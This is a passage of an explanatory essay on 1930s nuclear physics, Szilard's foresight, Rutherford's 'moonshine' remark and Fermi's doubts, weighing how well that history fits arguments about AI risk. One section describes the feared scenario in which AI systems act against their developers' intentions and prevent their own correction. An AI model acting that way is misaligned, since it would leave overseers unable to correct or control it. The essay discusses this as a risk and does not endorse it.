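# The 1930s nuclear physicists and the analogy to AI risk: what the comparison gets right and where it fails

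## The physics and the events of 1932 to 1945

The nuclear research that led to the first atomic bombs began in 1933, when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and ended in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Several physicists saw early on that a weapon might be possible. Some tried to keep the relevant results secret, some urged governments to build a bomb before Nazi Germany could, and some later tried to limit its use. People who worry about advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) often cite the episode as a precedent. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning against such AI, retells it in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. Historians and policy scholars dispute how well the precedent fits.

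### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. The number of protons determines the element. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons. A nucleus repels an approaching proton because both have a positive charge, but it does not repel a neutron, so neutrons can get inside more easily.

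When a neutron enters a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits into two large pieces. This process, called fission, releases energy and two or three secondary neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A single fission has no practical use. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the gap between one split atom and a useful number at more than 20 orders of magnitude. A chain reaction can close that gap because each nuclear reaction triggers, on average, at least one more.

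Whether a chain reaction happens depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Reactor engineers usually define k equivalently as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, as in the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1.

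Suppose one nucleus splits. The next generation contains k fissions on average, the one after that k × k, and the nth generation kⁿ. Eighty generations on, the three cases look like this:

| k | Fissions in generation 10 | Fissions in generation 80 | All fissions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

The fractions in the first row are averages over many chains. If 5,000 separate chains start at k = 0.9, they will produce, on average, about one fission in total in the eightieth generation. The total in the last row is close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. In a bomb, those 80 doublings take about a millionth of a second, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Explosive chain reaction*, and release as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT.

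Whether k is above or below 1 matters more than its exact size. At k = 1.1 the eightieth generation has about 2,000 fissions, roughly ten million times as many as at k = 0.9. A physicist who can measure k only to within 10 or 20 per cent may therefore be unable to tell a dud from a working device.

When k is 2, the last generation of fissions releases half the energy, the one before it a quarter, and the last five together about 97 per cent. This is a problem for bomb designers because the heat makes the uranium expand, neutrons then escape more easily, and k falls below 1. In *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (2017), Reed calculates that a core of two critical masses needs to expand by only about a centimetre before the reaction shuts down. Only about 2 per cent of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split.

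### What raises or lowers k

Each fission frees two or three neutrons, but a lump of uranium does not ordinarily explode, because most of those neutrons are lost without causing another fission. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the US government's official account of the bomb project in 1945, listed four possible fates for a neutron in a chapter called *Statement Of The Problem*, now on the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The neutron can escape from the uranium, be captured by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, be captured by an impurity, or cause a fission. A chain reaction continues only if fission produces more neutrons than the other three processes remove.

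A larger lump of fissile material loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because neutrons escape through the surface but cause fissions throughout the volume. Doubling a sphere's radius makes its surface four times as large and its volume eight times as large. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that sustains a chain reaction in a given arrangement, so it varies with the design. For a bare sphere of pure uranium-235, it is 52 kilograms, according to Reed. A metal jacket a few centimetres thick, which reflects neutrons back into the core, can cut that by half or more, and compressing the core to a higher density also reduces it.

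Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons split uranium-235 most readily. At some speeds in between, uranium-238 is very likely to absorb a neutron without splitting. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, so this absorption can stop the chain reaction. The remedy is a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons. Its atoms must be light, because a neutron loses more speed when it hits something near its own weight, and they must not absorb neutrons. Ordinary water is unsuitable because it absorbs too many. Impurities do so much damage that, on Smyth's figures, neither the uranium nor the moderator could contain more than a few parts per million of many elements.

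With a good moderator, natural uranium can sustain a steady chain reaction, and a device that does this is called a reactor. It would not work as a bomb, because a chain of slowed neutrons builds up so gradually that the uranium would blow itself apart before much of it had split. A bomb needs fast neutrons and a material that splits easily without a moderator. By 1941 physicists knew of two ways to get such a material, and the United States went on to use both. One was to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is extremely laborious because the two are chemically identical. The other was to run a reactor, in which some of the uranium-238 turns into a new element, plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically.

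### From the neutron to Hiroshima

When James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus was Ernest Rutherford, who had first shown in 1911 that atoms have one. The following year Szilard, who had left Germany soon after Hitler took power, read a newspaper report of a talk by Rutherford and thought of the chain reaction while crossing a London street. The usual date, given in the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, is 12 September 1933, but it is not certain. Szilard told the story in two versions, and the BBC's *A Point of View* places the moment in October. His idea was to find an element that gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He did not know which element would do this, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and, as Byers (2002) recounts in *Fermi and Szilard*, wanted the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

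That same year Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who later built the first reactor, fired neutrons at uranium in Rome. He split the uranium but believed he had made heavier elements, and nobody recognized the mistake for four years.

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced much lighter elements. They sent the result to their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped Nazi persecution and was living in Sweden. She and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out that the nucleus was splitting in two, and they published *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* in *Nature* in February 1939. According to *Lise Meitner and the Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Scientific American, 1998), no theory had predicted fission. Szilard had imagined the chain reaction five years before anyone knew of a reaction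 that could sustain one.

Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist of atomic structure, brought news of fission to New York in January 1939, and he and Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington on the 26th. Within two weeks Bohr had proposed that the fissions caused by slow neutrons occurred in the rare isotope uranium-235.

Physicists now needed to know how many secondary neutrons fission released. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, three teams had an answer in March 1939. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had discovered artificial radioactivity with his wife Irène, led one in Paris. The other two were at Columbia University in New York, where Fermi worked with Herbert Anderson and Szilard with Walter Zinn. All three teams found enough neutrons to make a chain reaction conceivable. The physicists disagreed about whether to publish such results, and the Paris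 group published its own in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April.

That summer Szilard visited his old friend Albert Einstein, first with Eugene Wigner and then with Edward Teller, both fellow Hungarians. (Teller later became the chief advocate of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.) On 2 August Einstein signed a letter Szilard had drafted, urging President Roosevelt to secure uranium supplies and support fission research. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and the letter did not reach Roosevelt until 11 October. Its first practical result was a committee with $6,000 to spend.

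Early in 1940 Frisch and another émigré, Rudolf Peierls, both then at the University of Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum to the British government. They had calculated that a bomb using pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons would have a small critical mass. Reed gives their estimate as about a pound, while the American Institute of Physics gives it as about 5 kilograms. Both figures are at least ten times too low, which Reed attributes to Frisch and Peierls assuming that uranium-235 splits more readily than it does. The error made a bomb look much easier to build than it was. The memorandum prompted the British government to start work, and in July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was likely to be feasible. Roosevelt heard of its findings that October and authorised planning for a full-scale effort. The US Army took over in August 1942 with what became the Manhattan Project.

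Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It was a stack of graphite bricks and lumps of uranium, with k barely above 1, and it produced about half a watt that day, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, on the Atomic Archive. In April 1943 scientists began to gather at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the bombs. Separating the uranium and making the plutonium took enormous factories elsewhere, which employed hundreds of thousands of people and cost close to $2 billion.

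Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready. On 16 July the Los Alamos scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in a test code-named Trinity. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Memorial University's *Nuclear Fission Explosions* lists their yields as 14,000 and 22,000 tons of TNT. Most of the victims died of blast and burns, not radiation.

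### What people fear from advanced AI

Most people who fear advanced AI are thinking of loss of control rather than a bomb. They fear that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions and that nobody will be able to reliably correct them. Developers train an AI system on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot read off what it will pursue once it is capable enough to act on its own. In a weak system, someone eventually fixes a fault of this kind. A system that plans and writes software better than its developers might prevent the fix, and the most pessimistic writers think that human extinction could follow. Many of them also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. Either could in principle happen without the other, but the two fears usually appear together because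 fast improvement may leave little time to notice that something has gone wrong.

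## Who compares AI researchers with the nuclear physicists, and why

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity, drew the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted by August 2006 and published in 2008. He cited Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as an example of a leading expert getting it wrong. He also used the threshold at k = 1 to suggest that an AI might likewise jump in intelligence once it passed some critical point. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he used Fermi as the example of a mistaken expert.

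Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the story of Rutherford and Szilard in *Of myths and moonshine* in November 2014 (Russell, 2014). The website Edge.org had just published *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation in which Jaron Lanier, also a computer scientist, likened the idea of AI to a religion. The conversation was partly an answer to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works (MIRI, 2014). Russell used Szilard's example to argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that the kind of AI behind these warnings was centuries away.

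People had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI, which had an interest in this story being true, set out to check it and to see whether it held lessons for AI. Katja Grace's 72-page study, which MIRI announced in *New report* in 2015, supported the story only in part. Grace concluded that Szilard forecast well, but that his efforts to slow the German bomb may not have made much difference. MIRI added that nobody had independently vetted these conclusions.

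Politicians and executives took up the comparison after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 hundreds of AI and policy experts signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both signed, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the nuclear historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts that Altman told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was a precedent for regulating AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent agency for AI. Elon Musk went further than the statement and called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, as quoted in Klyman and Piliero's *AI and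 the A-bomb* (2024).

The signatories took a position only on how large the danger is, so someone could agree with them and still think AI researchers are nothing like the physicists of 1939.

### The readers of Richard Rhodes

Many people who work on AI know the physicists from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a 900-page history that won a Pulitzer Prize. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI*, by someone who works on AI policy, suggests that AI developers like the book because much of it is about people doing science and engineering while thinking about the consequences.

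The book is especially popular at Anthropic. Cory Weinberg (2026) reports in The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* that Amodei counts it among his favourites and has said he identifies with Szilard. The company's staff book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak late in 2025. Szilard is an ambiguous model for the head of an AI company. He urged the US government to take up fission research in 1939 and opposed using the bomb on Japan in 1945, so his example can support building a dangerous technology as well as restraining it. He also never ran the bomb project, whereas Amodei runs Anthropic.

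Rhodes himself has doubts. He told Weinberg that he was first struck by the "moral panic side" of the alarm over AI. When the British began burning coal in the seventeenth century, he said, preachers called it the devil's excrement, and cars later stirred protests too. In each case society slowly developed legal, moral and cultural controls on the new technology, though coal is a weak source of reassurance because burning it has damaged the climate. Amodei, by contrast, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Their disagreement is partly about which precedent to choose. Society will have time to adjust if AI resembles cars, but may not if it resembles the bomb, and nobody can tell from either precedent which one AI resembles.

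Some readers accept the comparison but think AI developers are drawing on the wrong book. *Notes on Dark Sun* recommends Rhodes's sequel to *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, about the hydrogen bomb, as a closer match to the present. In the period the sequel covers, the United States already had a powerful new technology and was scaling it up in a race with a communist rival, while secrets leaked.

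### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

People who want AI to advance faster also use the comparison. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a Manhattan Project for AI, and some readers thought he was promoting one. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

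The idea was already common in 2019, when the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina wrote *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They quote a former director at DARPA, the US military's research agency, who thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build an AI with "the competence of a three-year old". Their five differences are these:

1. The project relied on about fifty years of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence.
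2. The builders of the bomb had a clear problem and, after Trinity, no doubt that they had solved it. AI researchers do not agree on what would count as general intelligence.
3. Scientists fleeing Europe had gathered in the United States, where the war allowed the government to put them to work on a single goal. AI experts work for many companies with different aims.
4. The project's budget came to about $30 billion in 2019 money, and no AI programme came near that.
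5. The scientists feared a Nazi bomb, and concerns about AI do not reach that scale.

The difference in funding has since disappeared. Klare (2025) writes in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* that five American technology companies were expected to spend $320 billion on construction in 2025 alone. But the companies compete with one another, so the AI effort still lacks the single direction that Martin and Halina thought essential. The Manhattan Project's cost also came largely from haste. The computer scientist Boaz Barak notes in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) that rather than choose between three methods, its leaders pursued all three at once in case two failed.

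Barak's account also makes the contrast in scientific knowledge look less sharp. The US government approved the project mainly on pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had demonstrated a chain reaction, and the scientists then met many unexpected obstacles. But he agrees that the bomb was far easier to predict than AI is. Physicists could estimate its size and power in advance, if sometimes badly, and nobody can calculate the abilities of a future AI system in a comparable way. Martin and Halina inferred that a crash programme is a risky investment when the underlying principles are unknown. AI companies have still made their systems much more capable without first discovering them, largely by spending more on computing.

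Some of the urgency now comes from politicians. Launching his AI Action Plan in July 2025, President Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". The nuclear comparison can be used to argue for haste or against it, and Klare used it to criticize Trump's plan. He defines an "Oppenheimer moment" as one in which senior officials release a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or adopting rigorous safeguards, and he thinks the plan is the most significant such moment since 1945.

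All five differences bear on whether a crash programme for AI would succeed, and a reader could accept them all and still think AI as dangerous as the bomb. Martin and Halina allow one likeness. The Manhattan Project's scientists produced working bombs but could not control what governments did with them, and Martin and Halina expect the same of AI. This likeness is closer to the worry about danger. They prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal amid disputes over who should control it, and which needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid comparison describes well how AI spreads through an economy, but it helps less with loss of control, since nobody feared that the grid would resist its engineers.

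### Hatz's review of 43 works

Most academic authors who draw the comparison use the nuclear precedent to work out how to govern AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 of their works. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, and followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to military AI. These rules suit her purpose, but they bias the sample toward authors who find the precedent useful, because those who think it useless are unlikely to base recommendations on it.

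Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address. Some study the early years of a new technology, mainly through the physicists' secrecy and the post-war plans for international control. Others deal with international security and borrow ideas such as deterrence, although most scholars reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is not a specific weapon. The works on international institutions often start from the IAEA and usually find it a poor model for AI. Those on domestic safety draw on the rules for nuclear power stations, liability for nuclear accidents and the reporting of near misses, and have little to do with bombs. Russell also made this last kind of comparison recently, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He argued that if people tolerate a one in ten million yearly chance of a reactor meltdown, the chance of extinction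 they tolerate should be ten to a hundred times smaller.

Critics of nuclear-inspired policies usually object that AI is too different from nuclear technology. Hatz replies that the analogy has three uses that do not depend on close similarity.

The nuclear analogy supplies concepts for AI policy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares attack because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". States would deter one another from trying to build superintelligence alone by being able to attack the infrastructure it needs. The analogy also supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A plan for AI that locks in one country's lead could fail in the same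 way. Finally, the analogy widens the range of policies that policymakers are willing to consider. Serious people once proposed that nations hand over their most powerful weapon to an international body, so similar proposals for AI deserve a hearing.

The argument is persuasive for concepts and for imagination. An idea such as deterrence can be tested against the facts about AI wherever it came from, and a failed proposal can still widen a debate. Warnings are harder to defend. The failure of the Baruch Plan is evidence about AI only if whatever caused it is also present in the AI case. Hatz also takes a warning from Ord, who argues that secrets will leak from AI laboratories because they leaked from Los Alamos. That follows only if AI laboratories share whatever made Los Alamos prone to leaks. Hatz is right that the differences can also teach a lesson, by showing that a nuclear policy is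 unsuitable for AI, but this mainly helps people who were planning to copy the policy.

### Arguing from a single case

Writers who use the precedent admit its limits. Ord likens it to hearing about another traveller's journey in a nearby land, which can be useful but is not a map of one's own route. He also notes that we cannot directly observe what would have happened if events had gone differently. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of the Baruch Plan is among Hatz's 43 works, add that they studied only one case and that the historical record may be biased.

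Many of the lessons drawn from the nuclear physicists depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Barak, for example, thinks that without the Manhattan Project several countries would have built the bomb a few years later, at about the same time. He infers that a pause in AI would do little good in the long run and might let several competitors draw level. He may be right about the bomb, but nobody can test the claim.

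Rutherford's case refutes the claim that leading experts always see a dangerous technology coming, but it doesn't show how often experts are wrong, or how often the people they dismiss are right. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, questions how much they can draw from Rutherford and Fermi. It is easy to collect examples of people whose warnings came true. *The end is nigh*, a Spectator review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, remarks that sceptics in the book's stories scoff at the alarmist shortly before dying horribly.

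People who reject the analogy can also oversimplify the history. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI is harder to control partly because nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use. Röhrlich disputes this kind of claim, writing that in most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons, the parties disagreed about where the line was. The lines came out of years of negotiation and were not simply a property of uranium. Nuclear technology may therefore have clearer lines than AI because governments have spent decades regulating it, which they have not done with AI.

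### Eight separate claims

Few people who invoke the physicists need the whole story to carry over. They rely on one or more of these claims:

- A few people can foresee a dangerous technology while leading experts dismiss it.
- Researchers can slow such a technology by keeping results secret.
- Fear that a rival will build it first is a good reason to build it.
- Scientists can calculate beforehand whether an experiment might cause a global catastrophe.
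- AI could improve itself in a runaway process that resembles a chain reaction.
- AI is dangerous in the way that nuclear weapons are.
- The scientists who create a technology keep some say over its use.
- An international body could control AI as some people hoped to control the atom.

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. Szilard's foresight would still be impressive if his secrecy had achieved nothing, and the case for a Manhattan Project for AI doesn't depend on runaway growth. Some of the claims are also in tension with each other. If Rutherford's example shows that eminent scientists misjudge what is possible, there is less reason to trust their calculations that an experiment is safe.

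## What Szilard predicted and what leading physicists dismissed

Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy concluded in 1903 that all atoms probably hold enormous energy, as Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* recounts. H. G. Wells read Soddy and based *The World Set Free* on the idea, writing the novel in 1913 and publishing it the next year. In it, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry switches to atomic power, and in 1956 atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. The survivors set up a world government.

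The Joliot-Curies discovered artificial radioactivity in January 1934, so Wells's date was off by a few weeks. That must have been luck, because he had no idea how anyone would release the energy. His bombs are also not much like real ones. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) describes each as small but burning indefinitely, which makes old battlefields uninhabitable.

Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled that it impressed him greatly but that he took it for fiction. Also in 1932, an acquaintance, Otto Mandl, told him that mankind could escape endless wars only by devoting itself to leaving the Earth. Szilard, who had not yet worked in nuclear physics, answered that if he ever came to agree, he would probably go into the field, because nothing else could power the journey.

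### A chain reaction without fission

Beryllium was Szilard's first candidate for an element that gives off two neutrons for each one it absorbs. A beryllium nucleus contains the same particles as two helium nuclei and a neutron. If those parts weigh less than the whole, the missing mass is released as energy when the nucleus breaks up. According to the masses published at the time, the parts did weigh less, and Szilard thought that a neutron might be enough to set off the breakup. But the published mass of helium was too low, as the physicist Hans Bethe later found. The parts actually weigh slightly more than the whole, so it takes energy to break up a beryllium nucleus.

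Szilard applied for his patent in March 1934 and revised it until April 1935. The chain reaction he described relied on dineutrons, which are pairs of neutrons bound together:

1. A carbon-12 nucleus absorbs a dineutron, keeps one neutron to become carbon-13, and releases the other.
2. A beryllium-9 nucleus absorbs the free neutron, becomes beryllium-8, and releases a dineutron.
3. The dineutron enters another carbon nucleus, and the cycle starts again.

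One round would release about 3.3 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, compared with about 200 MeV from the fission of a uranium nucleus. But dineutrons fall apart almost at once, so the chain cannot start. Even if they held together, each round would start and end with one particle, so the multiplication factor k could never exceed 1, and any losses would make the chain die out.

Szilard also considered a chain that would grow, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two. A bomb needs a chain of this form, but each step uses about 1.7 MeV, so the neutrons would soon be too slow to continue the chain. By the final version he had added a tetraneutron, made of four neutrons, which does not exist as a stable particle.

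Szilard's most accurate passage was in the first draft, but he then cut it. He wrote that a chain of ordinary neutrons would need a "metastable" element, one with enough mass to release energy when it breaks up, and named uranium and thorium as examples. He was still not describing fission. He took uranium's radioactivity as the sign that it was unstable, but that kind of decay gives off helium nuclei, not the neutrons he needed.

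The historian Alex Wellerstein, who studies nuclear secrecy, discussed the patent with Grace in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) and called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". Szilard looked like a crank in 1934 because he had assumed a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and no experiment supported any of his guesses. Wellerstein thinks the physicists who ignored Szilard were neither foolish nor unimaginative. Szilard looks like a visionary because, when he heard about fission in January 1939, he could quickly see which of his old ideas were good, since he had been thinking about them for five years. This verdict seems fair, though it gives too little credit to one of those ideas. Szilard had already worked out that a chain reaction needs a critical mass, and that idea applied to fission unchanged.

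Szilard found hardly anyone willing to pay for a test of his idea. He thought £2,000 would cover the apparatus and someone to test each of the 92 elements. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. According to his biographer William Lanouette, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview*, Szilard also went to the head of General Electric in Britain and then to the Army, and both thanked him and did nothing.

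The £2,000 might not have led Szilard to discover fission years early, even though uranium was on his list. Fermi's group bombarded uranium in 1934 and did not realize that it had split the nucleus. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed it up. Wellerstein would not guess how Szilard might have done, but he notes that Szilard was better at theory than at experiments. Szilard would, however, have been looking for neutrons, which Fermi was not. In the summer of 1934 Szilard helped develop the kind of neutron source that he later used to find the secondary neutrons from uranium in a single afternoon.

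By the end of 1938 Szilard had run out of candidate elements. The last was indium, and he showed that neutrons did not split it. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann were sending off their paper on uranium that week. Szilard heard about it in January and telegraphed on the 26th to cancel his letter. The American Nuclear Society writes that his concept "worked the first time" anyone tried it, in December 1942, but this leaves out his failed attempts with beryllium and indium.

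### What Szilard was afraid of

Szilard wanted the patent kept secret because he believed that a chain reaction could cause violent explosions. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. According to AI Impacts, he told the Admiralty that the process might lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", and that foreign powers might use them. The Hiroshima bomb was as powerful as he had predicted.

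It is less clear how worried Szilard was about Germany at this stage. Lanouette says he feared from the beginning that German scientists might be pursuing the same idea. Wellerstein thinks Szilard was less concerned in 1934 than in 1939, and probably didn't believe anyone else was working on his idea. In either case, Szilard was afraid of what a hostile government might do with a bomb.

Hardly any scientist in the 1930s warned that nuclear physics might end humanity. Frédéric Joliot-Curie came closest. In his Nobel lecture of December 1935, he said he expected scientists to bring about explosive transmutations one day, with each reaction setting off others. If such a reaction spread to all the elements of the planet, he said, it would cause a cataclysm, which he compared to the stars that astronomers sometimes see flare up. He was describing an accident, as was Edward Teller when he worried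 in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

The fear that people would wipe themselves out with nuclear weapons became prominent after the war, once the hydrogen bomb was in prospect. Szilard said on American radio in February 1950 that someone could design hydrogen bombs to kill everyone on Earth with radioactive dust. Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked in their manifesto of July 1955 whether the human race would put an end to itself. So anyone who says Szilard foresaw a threat to human survival in 1933 is about fifteen years too early. His patent is a precedent for predicting a powerful weapon, but Joliot-Curie's brief aside is a better precedent for the fear that a technology might destroy everyone without anyone intending it.

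### What Rutherford meant by moonshine

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. The press was excited, and New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that Reynolds's put the pair on its front page. Wells's novel and a more recent play had already given the public a picture of atomic doom. When Rutherford spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933, his remark about moonshine was partly a response to the press's excitement.

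Reports of Rutherford's remarks differ. *The Times*, as quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reported him calling the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in it was talking moonshine. *The New York Times* printed a more cautious version, limited to "the means at present at our disposal". *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called the expectations "the merest moonshine" without that qualification. A 1939 biography reports him saying that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. In his native New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

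Rutherford was right if he was speaking only about the means available in 1933, but if he said "ever", he was proved wrong within a decade.

He was certainly right about protons. A proton that gets into a lithium nucleus releases about 17 MeV, much more than the proton's own energy. But the nucleus repels protons, and at half a million volts only about one in a hundred million gets in. The experimenter therefore uses about 50 million MeV to accelerate protons for every 17 MeV released, and nobody has since built a power station on this principle. *Advent calendar #23* likens the process to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine.

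Neutrons avoid the repulsion, and a chain reaction supplies its own neutrons, so they don't have to be produced separately. Rutherford knew about the first advantage. He had predicted the neutron twelve years before Chadwick found it, and *Nature*'s report of the Leicester talk describes it as "a very powerful weapon of research". By the 1930s he also knew that large numbers of neutrons would release atomic energy quickly, according to Science News, but he knew of no source that could produce enough of them. Szilard thought the reaction itself might be the source.

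The historian John Jenkin argued in a 2011 study that Rutherford saw the danger and played it down, as part of "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a devastating new weapon. Rutherford did have such worries. During the First World War he remarked that a pound of radium contains as much energy as 100 million pounds of coal, and he was not eager for anyone to release that energy quickly while countries still went to war.

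That remark makes Jenkin's reading possible, but it falls well short of an admission, and Rutherford had little reason to recommend the neutron in the same talk if he was trying to hide the danger. The simpler explanation is that he was irritated by newspaper stories and was thinking of protons. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford did not believe his own public dismissal, so it is not an example of an expert's mistake. It would still be a reason to distrust what experts say about dangerous research, because they may hide what they believe.

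### Einstein's birds and Fermi's ten per cent

Einstein doubted atomic power for much the same reason as Rutherford. In Pittsburgh in December 1934, he told reporters that splitting atoms by bombardment was like shooting birds in the dark in a place with few birds. He was right about bombardment, but he cannot have been rejecting Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, because he had not heard of it. When Szilard explained it to him in the summer of 1939, Einstein said he had never thought of it.

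Fermi is a better test because he considered the idea itself. Around the end of January 1939, Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that they should keep it secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and that by remote he meant 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

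The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Fermi's 1939 dismissal straight after Szilard's 1933 walk through London. It also calls Hitler Germany's "new chancellor", although by 1939 he had held the post for six years. A reader could easily think Fermi was rejecting Szilard's idea as it stood in 1933. Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to show that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. They ask what physical argument Fermi could have had, and suspect that the idea just felt crazy to him.

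Fermi's estimate of a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction was probably too low, but he had thought about the question. By Szilard's own account, Fermi had come up with the idea independently, had talked about it at a meeting in Washington, and was soon running an experiment to look for the neutrons. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons a fission releases, and even with two or three, natural uranium might absorb too many of them. Szilard had a reason to be more confident. Heavy nuclei contain a larger proportion of neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the two pieces of a split uranium nucleus have neutrons to spare and are likely to shed some.

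Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn, saw the neutrons on 3 March. For a while after that, the physicists were too optimistic rather than too sceptical. That summer Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson found that uranium in water gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and they were inclined to conclude that the combination would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek visited and told them it would not, because the water absorbed too many neutrons, and if they used less of it the uranium would absorb more.

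Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative and disagreed mainly about what that required. For Fermi it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while for Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. They could therefore have agreed that the probability of a chain reaction was 10 per cent and still argued about secrecy.

### The argument from expert error

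Stuart Russell dates Szilard's idea to less than 24 hours after Rutherford's speech. Yudkowsky points out that Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium would not sustain a chain reaction, only a few years before he produced one himself. Their argument is roughly this:

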